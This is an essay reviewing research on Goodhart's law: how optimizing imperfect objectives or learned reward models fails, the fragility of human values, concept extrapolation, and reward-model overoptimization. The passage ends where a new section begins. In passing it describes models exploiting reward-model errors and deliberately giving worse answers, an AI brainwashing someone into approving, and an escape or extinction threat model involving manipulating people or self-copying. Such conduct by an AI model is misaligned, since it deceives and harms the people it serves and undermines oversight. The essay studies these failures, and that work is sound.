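Moissanite can pass a jeweller's thermal probe test for diamond, but a laboratory can show that it isn't one. Most familiar stories about Goodhart's law also involve a failure that people can recognize. Charlie Steiner's *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last essay in his series *Reducing Goodhart*, mentions dolphins that got a reward for each piece of trash they brought to their trainers and learned to tear the trash into smaller pieces. The trainers obviously wanted a clean pool, so anyone can see that the reward failed.

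A crystal made of carbon-14 poses a different kind of problem, because even a chemist who knows everything about it can't tell from the old concept of diamond whether it counts as diamond. A detector that accepts the crystal hasn't made a mistake. People can decide what to call it, and little depends on that decision, though much more would depend on a similar decision about what makes a life go well.

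We can tell these failures apart by asking whether more information about the outcome would settle the question. If it would, a search that goes wrong has exploited an error. It hasn't if people who know all the facts still can't decide, although it may have produced something that many of them hate.

### Concepts whose parts come apart

People with a strong grip usually have strong arms, but the person with the strongest grip rarely has the strongest arms. Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, argues that the same is true of different measures of happiness. Scandinavian countries rank highest when surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when surveys ask about positive emotion, and African countries when they ask about meaning.

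Alexander imagines a child who learns the word "happy" from clear cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. She can't learn from these examples whether happiness is satisfaction with life or positive emotion. Two people who learned the word this way might agree on 99.9% of questions and never notice that their concepts differ. But they would disagree about whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier, and Alexander sees no objective way to choose between their answers.

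*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* argues that meaning and positive emotion are negatively correlated even in ordinary life, because the most meaningful lives involve constant struggle. If so, the parts of happiness conflict at much less extreme levels than Alexander supposes. His argument still works, because it only requires agreement about clear cases such as the millionaire and the prisoner.

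Alexander then applies the argument to morality. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who think morality consists of rules all agree that stealing from the poor is wrong. At the extremes, he suggests, utilitarians would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and religious believers would have everyone sing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. This differs from the grip strength example, because someone with a great grip still has fairly strong arms, while each of these two groups would find the other's future abominable. He compares the moral views to train lines that share a track through the city and then end in opposite places.

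Concepts that agree closely on some cases can disagree this much on others. Suppose a life contains x units of pleasure and y units of meaning. Mr. Red scores it as 0.6x + 0.4y. Ms. Green thinks a good life needs both, so she scores it as √(xy). They both give 5 to a life with five units of each. For a life with six units of pleasure and five of meaning, Mr. Red gives 5.6 and Ms. Green gives about 5.5. Now suppose an AI has 100 units to divide between pleasure and meaning. Mr. Red's best outcome is 100 units of pleasure and no meaning, which he scores at 60 and Ms. Green scores at 0.

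The conflict can also occur within one person. Alexander thinks his own morality amounts to following all the lines at once, so he finds every destination repugnant. One commenter asked where this disgust could come from if he had no real moral system. Another answered that an immediate reaction differs from a considered judgment. People sometimes overrule their reactions, as when they decide that an animal's cuteness shouldn't affect whether it is wrong to kill it. So someone could react strongly to an extreme outcome and still have no settled opinion about it after careful thought.

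### Values without a true target

Steiner raises a similar doubt about the idea of a target V. Yudkowsky's argument compares a proxy U with V, which assumes that each person has a fixed set of values that an AI could copy well or badly. But people are physical systems, and an observer has to choose how to model them in order to say what they value. A reluctant addict can be described as wanting heroin, or as not wanting it but suffering from a compulsion, and both descriptions fit the same behaviour. According to Steiner, even complete knowledge of a person's brain might leave several acceptable models of what they want.

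Steiner therefore restates Goodhart's law as a conflict between models of human values. When an AI makes the world extremely good according to one model, the result is often bad according to others. One reader objected that Steiner had shown only that values are hard to infer, not that they don't exist. The same reader noted that Goodhart arguments don't depend on V, the true target, being real. They start from a true target to show that a proxy fails even in that best case, so without one the difficulty remains and may get worse.

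In Steiner's version, engineers can still compare several learned models with one another, though they can't compare any of them with an unknown V. Suppose an AI has ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate a strange meal at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000. The average is 101.8, so an AI that treated each model as equally likely to be the true one would serve the meal. Steiner thinks no single model is the true one, so the AI doesn't have to average them. It can give more weight to the low ratings and serve something else.

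He wants an AI that responds to the full range of things people value, avoids obvious harm and is reluctant to push the world into states where models of human preferences disagree. He also wants it to learn people's meta-preferences, which include how they want it to model them and settle conflicts between their desires. For example, someone who likes both dancing and sugar doesn't want an AI to conclude that they should stay at home eating sugar forever.

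Steiner denies that this caution would make an AI miss a paradise that only one model could recognize. He thinks the whole notion of human preferences breaks down in such strange states, which is bad in itself. A commenter pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if people want AI to invent new technologies. An AI that avoided all unfamiliar states would then have no options, so it needs some way of extending human concepts to new cases.

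### Extending a concept to new cases

Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for cases where the concepts used to define a goal stop working in a new situation or a new model of the world (AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, 2022). *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, defines concept extrapolation as the ability to extend a concept safely from one context to a more general one. *Concept extrapolation key posts* gives the extreme example of having to define "human beings" in terms of quantum fields, where the original concept may make little sense.

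Armstrong's *Value generalisation 2* (2026) describes a classifier that was trained to tell wolves from huskies but learned to detect light backgrounds, because the wolves in its training photographs stood on snow. "Wolf" and "light background" are two ways to generalise from the same training data, and they classify a picture of a husky on snow differently. A system that kept track of both could notice the conflict and ask a person which one they meant. Armstrong considers this valuable even if the system can do nothing else.

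Whether an animal is a husky or a wolf has a right answer. Armstrong thinks values are harder because reality doesn't provide a similar test for them. If the concept "human" doesn't help an AI make predictions, the AI can drop it and model atoms instead. But if the AI is supposed to care about humans, it still needs some concept that picks them out, even when that concept no longer helps with prediction.

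Armstrong also warns that a verdict depends on which features of a case someone mentions. According to legend, Plato defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. Armstrong described the scene to the language model Claude 5 Fable, but called the chicken a small, pale fellow who was too stupid to be human. The model answered that the fellow was clearly human. The exchange is weak evidence about how well models extend concepts, because the model had only a misleading description. But an AI that judges plans from descriptions could fail in the same way if another system writes the descriptions to deceive it.

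An agent can also use the knowledge that its proxy is flawed. In Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), an agent knows its proxy U but not its target V = U + W. If each possible W is as likely as its opposite, −W, the differences cancel out on average and the agent maximizes U. Now suppose the agent also knows that the plan a, which maximizes U, would give a worse result than some default plan d. Then V(a) < V(d), so W(d) − W(a) > U(a) − U(d) ≥ 0. If W satisfies this condition, −W does not, so the possibilities no longer cancel out and the agent has a reason not to maximize U blindly.

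Commenters pointed out that the condition counts against only one plan. Unless the agent knows more about W, it may find a very different plan that also exploits the proxy for a very high score, and knowing that W is low for the first plan gives it no reason to expect a low W for the second. One commenter imagined someone who values x + 2y but maximizes x alone because they have never seen y change from 10. As x rises from 2 to 10, the true value rises from 22 to 30. But x and y draw on a shared supply of 20 units, so pushing x to 20 reduces y to zero and the true value to 20. Someone who knew only that maximizing x eventually does harm couldn't work out when to stop.

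If an AI has a list of rival extensions, it can choose the outcome whose lowest score is highest. A commenter on Alexander's essay suggested doing this after adjusting the scores so that they roughly agree on ordinary cases. In the example of pleasure and meaning, this rule picks 50 units of each, which Mr. Red and Ms. Green both score at 50, ten times the 5 they give an ordinary life. If keeping the ordinary world is an option, the rule never picks anything that one of the listed extensions rates below it. However, if every extension shares a mistake because the AI learned them all from the same data, a strong search could still exploit that mistake.

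### Whether other people's values are fragile too

In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) asks what follows if human value is fragile, as Yudkowsky claims, so that slightly wrong values lead to worthless outcomes under extreme optimization. Yudkowsky argues that an AI with every human value except the dislike of boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with such a future, and others would accept a blissful life in a simulation. If they still held these views after long reflection, Yudkowsky would have to regard their ideal futures the way he regards a future full of paperclips.

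According to the extremal Goodhart argument, any difference between two sets of values, however small, could lead to very different outcomes under strong optimization. Carlsmith compares people who want to maximize happiness with people who want only to minimize suffering. They may have similar brains and belong to the same communities, but at the extreme the happiness maximizers want endless bliss, while the suffering minimizers might prefer that nothing existed. Even people who want to maximize happiness could split over slightly different definitions of perfect pleasure. Taken to its limit, the argument would lead a person to distrust their own future self, because reading a book might change their values.

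This logically extends the fragility claim to people, but anyone who finds the conclusion absurd can use it as evidence against the claim. Someone who expects a kind stranger's ideal world to be wonderful already believes that some differences in values are harmless, and then needs a reason to think an AI's differences would be harmful. Carlsmith thinks many people would create futures far better than one full of paperclips. He suggests that if extreme optimization does little damage when people's values differ from each other's, this might show how much it would do when an AI's values differ from people's.

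The example of Mr. Red and Ms. Green shows that fragility depends on how values combine, as well as on how much they differ. She needs both pleasure and meaning, so his ideal outcome is worthless to her. Her ideal outcome, with 50 units of each, still scores 50 out of a possible 60 on his scale, because he can replace one with the other.

One commenter argued that if the arrival of powerful agents with different values were always bad for existing people, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive. Another replied that ordinary people don't have the power to rearrange galaxies. Carlsmith also thinks much of the trouble comes from imagining a single agent that takes over everything and optimizes as hard as it can. People can live together without having exactly the same values, partly because laws and limits on power mean they never find out what each of them would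 do as dictator. He warns that competing AI systems wouldn't be safe merely because none of them ruled the world. If none of them cared about people and people had no power, the systems would probably still treat people badly.

### A clean pointer to messy values

Wentworth replies to Steiner that human values could be messy and the right pointer to them still simple, just as simple mathematics describes the market that produces good nails. He adds that things often look messy until someone finds the right description. As a student he thought biology was inherently messy, but he later concluded he was wrong.

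Steiner thinks the pointer is messy too, because he has no clean rule for deciding which of his intuitions are his real values and which are biases. Wentworth answered that the line between them will look messy until someone finds the right formulation. He would count it as evidence against his view if many capable people with strong incentives looked for a formulation and failed, but few people have the skills to try.

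Byrnes sided with Steiner because of a problem that a better description of the brain wouldn't solve. "Steve's preferences right now" is a simple pointer, but those preferences conflict with one another and may concern things that don't exist, such as ghosts. An AI that follows them needs a further rule for handling such cases. If the rule is to do whatever Steve will approve of afterwards, the AI has a reason to brainwash him into approving.

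The nail market can avoid this problem because buyers use nails and find out which ones hold, and the market aggregates what they learn. A pointer to the value of an extreme outcome would have to draw on answers that people may not have, so Wentworth's reply works only if something else supplies them.

### Whether reflection would supply the answer

The usual candidate for a correct answer is the one people would reach through idealized reflection. Yudkowsky has proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, which he calls coherent extrapolated volition. On this view, Alexander's difficulty with extreme outcomes shows only that he hasn't finished thinking. The correct answer would be the one he would eventually reach, and an AI that pursued something else would simply be mistaken.

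Relying on reflection works if different ways of reflecting lead to the same conclusion. Steiner considers uploading, in which a machine copies a person's mind and destroys the brain in the process. He suspects that someone's view of whether this is good might depend on the order in which they read certain books. A commenter on Alexander's essay argues that if several copies of one person had nearly the same information and time to think but reached different conclusions because of their moods, no single conclusion would count as what that person really thinks.

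Carlsmith finds a related tension in Yudkowsky's position. Yudkowsky argues that false beliefs lead to failed predictions, which push different minds towards the same picture of the world, but that nothing similar corrects values. An AI that reflects on its goals could therefore end up with almost any values. Carlsmith asks why this wouldn't apply to people, whose minds are also full of conflicting impulses. He says the idea that most people would converge on the same values is a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He has since said that he expects slightly different versions of one person to end up with the same values in many cases. That is a guess, and it concerns much smaller differences than those between most people.

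Alexander exempts anyone who believes that moral facts exist independently of human opinion, since they can aim for whatever is actually good. In their view, every extreme outcome has a correct answer, and the danger is again that an AI's concept will be wrong about it.

People who doubt that such facts exist can still think that many comparisons have definite answers. A commenter on *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* imagines an empty world and two crowded ones, each crowded world containing both happy and miserable people. He can't say whether either crowded world is better than the empty one. But if the crowded worlds have about the same population, he is sure that the one with the higher proportion of happy people is better. An AI that chose the other crowded world would be making a mistake, even if nobody could say how either compares with the empty one.

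## When maximizing an imperfect objective does harm: what has been proved

Yudkowsky expects a powerful search to turn a small flaw in an AI's objective into a disaster, while Turner thinks an agent's values can be good enough without being perfect. Several theorems give conditions under which a flaw does serious damage, or under which it does little or none.

### Errors with light and heavy tails

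Suppose an option's score U is the sum of its true value V and an independent error X, where V and X are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Options that score 10 then have an average true value of 5, because value and error contribute equally to high scores. As in Garrabrant's counterexample to Yudkowsky, stricter selection always raises the average true value.

The result is different if very large errors are more common. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed errors, for which the probability of an error exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Financial returns are a familiar heavy-tailed quantity. The table compares the normal error with a heavy-tailed one, drawn from Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

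| Score U | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

With the heavy-tailed error, a score of 100 almost certainly comes from a huge error, because a true value near 100 is much rarer. Past a certain point, stricter selection therefore makes the result worse.

Kwa and colleagues proved that both patterns are general. If true value has no upper limit, and the error is independent of it and has a tail that shrinks fast enough, the average true value of the selected options rises without limit as the required score rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and large true values are sufficiently rarer than large errors, the result is what they call "catastrophic Goodhart", in which the average true value falls back to, but not below, that of a random option.

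### What heavy tails do to KL penalties

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a chatbot with a reward model and usually subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the chatbot's KL divergence from the original model. They hope the reward model is accurate for outputs like the original's. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty cannot guarantee good results if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed. In that case, some policy, or rule for choosing outputs, has an arbitrarily high average reward and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

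Suppose the probability that an output's reward exceeds t is 1/t³. Outputs with rewards above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. A policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the original model, raises the average reward by about 15 with a divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that instead produces outputs with rewards above a million once in 100,000 times achieves the same gain with about 0.0003 nats. If the rewards were normal with a standard deviation of 1, that gain would require at least 112 nats. When the extreme rewards come from errors, either policy is hardly better than the original model in true value.

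Training won't necessarily find such a policy, even though one exists. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty, reward and divergence will more likely grow together, which could allow true value to grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level. They imagine a model that can vary the quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error in the reward model, and how extreme those exploits are. Once its average reward is very high, giving worse answers reduces that reward only a little, while exploiting the error less often reduces it a lot. The model will therefore tend to give worse answers so that its exploits can become more extreme without increasing the divergence.

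Developers can avoid heavy tails by capping the reward, but a cap can be a mistake too. A stock-trading agent with a capped reward is penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues had two reward models, a small one from the OpenAssistant project and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha, score 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). They also had Starling score 16,000 texts by a Llama chatbot. The small model's scores for random strings and Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts both looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to interpret but consistent with a light tail.

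Random sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so they also searched for strings that Starling would score highly. The best string they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 13 nats from the chatbot's usual behavior. This would raise average reward by less than 0.03. With the same divergence, a developer could pick the best of more than a million ordinary outputs. The search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so it could have missed something much worse.

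If the errors were both light-tailed and independent of true value, strong optimization would keep raising true value. But experiments had already found overoptimization in small reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that errors depend on true value, and they show with an example why this matters. True values are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores are exact except for options worth between −1 and 1, whose scores contain a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The scores are unbiased and the errors are light-tailed. Yet an option that scores 10 is almost always a mediocre one with a large error, because a true value of 10 is far rarer than an error of 9 or 10. As selection gets stricter, the average true value approaches 1 and rises no further. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the mediocre options most likely to reach a very high score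 are the ones worth nearly 1.)

A concept with light-tailed errors can be perfectly accurate on excellent and terrible options and still fail under selection because it is inaccurate on the options in between.

### Proxies that leave something out

In these examples, selection wastes effort but leaves people no worse off than a random choice would. A proxy can do more damage when the things it counts compete for resources with things it leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world with several attributes that people want more of, where limited resources force trade-offs. A robot maximizes a proxy that counts only some of the attributes.

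They proved that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts, and improve its score.

One of their examples is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best the platform can do is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the platform ends with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, for a total value of about 14.1.

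Their main theorem covers every proxy that omits an attribute. If the omitted attribute can fall far enough, maximizing the proxy eventually brings total value below any chosen level. The theorem requires that, for any level of value, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set. Roughly, this means that anyone who keeps pushing the world in one direction will eventually run out of resources or fall below that level.

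Neth objects that this doesn't show that proxies do harm, because the omitted attribute may not be able to fall far enough. In his example, a state has x units of happiness and y units of beauty, neither of which can be negative. Its value is x + y, and a state is possible only if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 units of each, for a value of about 6.64. Maximizing happiness alone reduces beauty to 0 and raises happiness to about 4.25, so the value is also about 4.25. That is worse than starting at (3, 3), which has a value of 6, but better than starting at (2, 2), which has a value of 4. If beauty could fall to −10, the value would end up at about −5.7 from either starting point.

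Neth also objects that the compactness condition can't hold if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose we convert the values in his example to a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of the states. Optimizing the same proxy still moves the world from (3, 3) to a worse state, but the theorem no longer applies.

He proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance requires that in every best feasible state, some omitted feature is above its minimum. If this holds, maximizing the proxy can't lead to a best state. Actual Balance, which is stronger, requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state where that feature is at its minimum is worse than the current state. If this holds, maximizing the proxy eventually makes the world worse than it is today. In the example, both starting points satisfy Minimal Balance, but only (3, 3) satisfies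 Actual Balance.

Leaving a feature out of the proxy can be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, one feature takes so much of the limited resources that the best achievable state has none of it, so a proxy that ignores the feature still picks the best state. Neth's conditions describe only the end point of optimization. They don't specify how soon harm begins, and value may rise for a while first.

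### Omitting a feature and giving it the wrong weight

Neth's model covers only proxies that ignore something completely, and he notes that a proxy can also count everything but weigh it wrongly. The two mistakes can have very different results. If a proxy in his happiness and beauty example counts beauty twice as heavily as it should, maximizing it leads to about (2.74, 3.74), which has a value of about 6.47, or 97% of the maximum. Each additional unit of beauty takes more resources than the last, so even a planner that overrates beauty still produces plenty of happiness. If each unit took the same amount of resources, the same planner would put everything into beauty.

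An AI that knows only roughly how much people care about each part of a good outcome may do nearly as well as one that knows exactly. But an AI whose concept of a good outcome leaves out a part altogether will tend to sacrifice that part.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest keeping the omitted attributes fixed while the robot works. If the robot in Neth's example starts at (3, 3) and must keep y at 3, it can raise x to about 3.58, which improves the total from 6 to 6.58. They also prove that people can reach the best state by repeatedly changing which attributes the proxy counts, if the others stay fixed in the meantime. Neth replies that both methods require control over attributes people may be unable to measure, which is usually why they needed a proxy. He prefers to stop the optimization when things start getting worse, which requires people to notice in time and the AI to let them switch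 it off.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Another way to judge a flaw is to ask how much information about people's values an objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a lower bound on this amount for objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. In their model, the designers fix the objective first, and the agent then learns everything about its environment and maximizes that objective.

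Let v be the lowest average value that the designers consider safe, on a scale where values run from −1 to 1. Let q be a comparison value, the average result of maximizing the best objective unrelated to people's values, plus half of that result's standard deviation. Let p be the attainability of outcomes, which is the highest probability that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. A safe objective must then contain at least D/p bits of information about people's values, where

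D = v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q)).

D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability v and one that lands heads with probability q. If v is 0.5 and q is 0.01, D is about 2.33 bits. With those values, if p is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits.

A simplified version of the proof explains the two factors. Suppose the outcomes fall into a million groups, only one group will turn out to be attainable, and the designers don't know which. The agent will choose the highest-scoring outcome in that group, so a safe outcome must score highest in enough of the million groups. Ensuring this takes an average of at least 2.33 bits per group.

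The bound depends far more on how attainable the outcomes are than on the comparison value q. Reducing q from 0.01 to one in a trillion multiplies the bound by only about eight, while making outcomes a thousand times less attainable multiplies it by a thousand. A bound of 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, the size of a short novel stored as text. The bound becomes prohibitive only when each outcome is much less attainable than one in a million.

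Marklund and colleagues argue that this is realistic. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs, and few such records are attainable. They assume that each outcome takes a terabyte or more to describe, and estimate that a safe objective could require millions or billions of terabytes. But in the paper's formula, D depends on how many bits it takes to single out some safe outcome, not to describe one in full. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough.

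### Whether one outcome's value reveals another's

The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Someone who has correctly identified a concept would deny this. Yudkowsky's definition of diamond takes a few lines, yet it assigns a value to every possible history of the universe. Likewise, if people's values followed one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rules, 1,000 bits would be enough to identify the rule exactly, however many outcomes it covered.

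Marklund and colleagues recognize this limitation and prove a second theorem that allows some generalization. They divide the outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value, but knowing one group's value still gives no information about another's. The bound is the same, except that p is now the attainability of a group, the chance that a capable agent can bring about some outcome in it.

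A group of outcomes can be much easier to attain than a single outcome. If a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, at least one is attainable about 63% of the time, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than four. To show that the bound can stay large, Marklund and colleagues consider an environment without randomness and assume that either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is. The group is then no easier to attain than a single outcome, so the bound is still 2.3 million bits.

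They justify this assumption by arguing that similar outcomes are about equally attainable. That is plausible for two futures that differ in a few lines of a log file, but much less plausible for a broad concept such as "the power grid keeps running", which covers futures with different weather, demand and equipment. A capable agent could probably bring about at least one of those futures in almost any environment. The bound stays large only if people's values divide the possible futures into very many unrelated groups, each attainable only in rare circumstances.

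The second theorem therefore shows what follows if the concepts people care about don't generalize. It doesn't refute Wentworth, who expects them to. A small lower bound wouldn't prove him right either, because the true requirement could be much higher. The bound also doesn't determine how many labels people must provide, since an AI can learn about human values from books and other text too.

### When a bad result is a catastrophe

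Marklund and colleagues' bound depends on what an agent would achieve by maximizing an unrelated objective. They later decided this was a poor basis for defining catastrophe, because it relies on facts about the environment that aren't obvious, and proposed a new definition in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026).

The definition of catastrophe uses two reference points. The baseline value is what people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is what they can expect from a course of events unrelated to their preferences, which the definition formalizes as the probability distribution over events with the shortest description as a computer program. A result is catastrophic to degree η if it is at least a fraction η of the way down from the baseline value to the orthogonal value. A robot that breaks a vase does harm, but only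 to a degree η close to zero.

They illustrate this with a player of the video game Minecraft who has spent a long time building a city. A very short program can describe a world of random blocks or empty air, but not one that contains a city the player would like. The orthogonal value is therefore roughly the value of what remains after the player loses everything they have built. Worse results are possible. A player who is terrified of spiders would much rather have an empty world than a city of giant spiders, but an AI is unlikely to build such a city unless it is trying to upset the player.

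In a smaller example, a person has been moving towards a desirable square on a grid and will keep going. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so any result of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree 0.5. The same scale applies to Neth's example. If the world would otherwise stay at (3, 3), and an orthogonal world has neither happiness nor beauty, the fall from 6 to 4.25 is catastrophic to degree 0.29. A heavy-tailed reward that leaves a chatbot no better than its original model is not a catastrophe on this scale, provided the original was harmless.

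The theorems about proxies don't show that a real AI would cause a catastrophe. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a model would have to include to test the argument that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. It would need an environment in which an agent can take almost anything apart, and in which some outcomes stand for extinction. The agent would also need some realistic way around its restrictions, such as manipulating people or copying itself. The model would have to represent "human" and "harm" as patterns in something more fundamental, as they are in the real world, rather than as basic ingredients. Each requirement makes the model harder to solve, and a model that meets them all may be too hard to analyse. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the argument is correct.

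The requirement about basic ingredients matters most for concepts. In Neth's example, happiness and beauty are the coordinates x and y, so nobody has to find them in an AI's world model, and no plan can produce something that looks like beauty but isn't. The example can show what happens when an objective omits beauty, but not whether an AI's concept of beauty would stay correct under a search for extreme cases.

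### Stopping early, and errors that help

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. In their setup, an agent starts from the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or people's values, then shifts towards policies that score higher on the proxy, with a KL penalty that limits how far it moves. If some of the starting policies may really be better than others, a suitable proxy and a suitable amount of optimization will produce a gain, however few bits of information the proxy contains.

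This works because a small amount of optimization changes true value in proportion to the covariance between the proxy and true value among the starting policies. A crude proxy can have a positive covariance with true value even if its highest-scoring policy is terrible. Like the guarantee for quantilizers, this supports limiting how hard an agent searches. But the theorem doesn't establish when to stop or how large the gain will be, and the gain may be tiny.

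Some errors in the reward can be useful when training stops before reaching a maximum. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of outputs that score above the model's current average. Each output contributes to this change in proportion to how likely the model already is to produce it. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the model is initially much more likely to produce the mediocre output than the best one. Training first shifts nearly all the probability to the mediocre output and then stalls, because the model almost never produces the best one.

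If the designers mistakenly give the mediocre output −1 as well, training moves directly to the best output. Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is unlikely enough at the start. The proof covers a simplified model with a single prompt, but they saw a similar effect when they trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier, giving half the reward for each instruction followed sometimes taught the model only the easier one, while rewarding it only when it followed both could teach it both. In some other cases, half rewards worked better.

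In the proof, the mistaken reward still ranks the best output first, so a perfect maximizer would choose the same output as it would under the true reward. These helpful errors only change how quickly training reaches that output, so they don't make a proxy safer to maximize completely.

Shang and colleagues also proved that, for a limited time, errors on sufficiently improbable outputs make almost no difference to training. This may give some protection to a concept that is wrong only about very strange cases, but the guarantee weakens quickly. In a simple version of their setting, extending it by one unit of training time requires those outputs to start out about 22,000 times less probable. Such errors may remain harmless for much longer than the proof guarantees, but the theorem doesn't establish how long.

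## What happens to learned reward models as optimization increases

The theorems describe when a flawed objective does harm, but they don't predict how far a real learned objective can be optimized before it fails. Researchers have measured this for reward models, which AI companies use to train their products and which contain errors that nobody designed.

### A gold model in place of people

To see when a reward model fails, researchers need to know the true quality of the outputs it comes to favour, but having people judge them all is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead of human judges. They scored pairs of answers from a language model with this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with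 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons.

Next they optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and R the gain in gold score over the original model's average. The curves that fitted best were:

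- for best-of-n, R = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much the early optimization helps, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different shapes, not by deriving them from a theory. The second formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 draws (about 10 nats).

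Some algebra gives the peak of each curve and the point where the whole gain is gone.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β times the distance at the peak |
| KL divergence at which the gain is gone | 4 times the divergence at the peak | about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak |

Suppose α is 0.8 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at a divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 draws, and the gain falls to zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million draws. If a better proxy halves β to 0.1, the peak moves to 16 nats and the maximum gain doubles. A modest improvement in the proxy can therefore allow many more draws before the gold score starts to fall, if the formula still holds that far out.

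Reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or damage, because each of its steps starts from the result of the previous one, while best-of-n stays close to the original model. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

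### What delays the decline

Larger proxies did better. In best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same as proxies grew, and β fell. Gao and colleagues interpret β as mostly a measure of extremal Goodhart, the failure of a relationship outside the range where the proxy learned it. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length even where extra length no longer helps. On this reading, larger proxies learn relationships that hold over a wider range.

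More data also helped, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't improve it.

The size of the language model being optimized mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. They compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Because they tested only two sizes, this is weak evidence that stronger optimizers don't exploit a reward model more. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might not hold for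 models that could.

Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much like early stopping. It also allowed a higher proxy score at the same divergence, widening the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Fresh labels should help more. Suppose developers split training into k equal rounds and train a new reward model on new judgments before each one. If α and β stay the same and the rounds' distances add up to d, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of βd log k. Going from one round to two then adds as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly reports that retraining reward models on updated human feedback slows overoptimization,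 with smaller gains each time. But the formula applies only to errors that appear as the model moves away from familiar outputs, and new labels don't reduce the part of α lost to ordinary noise.

### Training without a separate reward model

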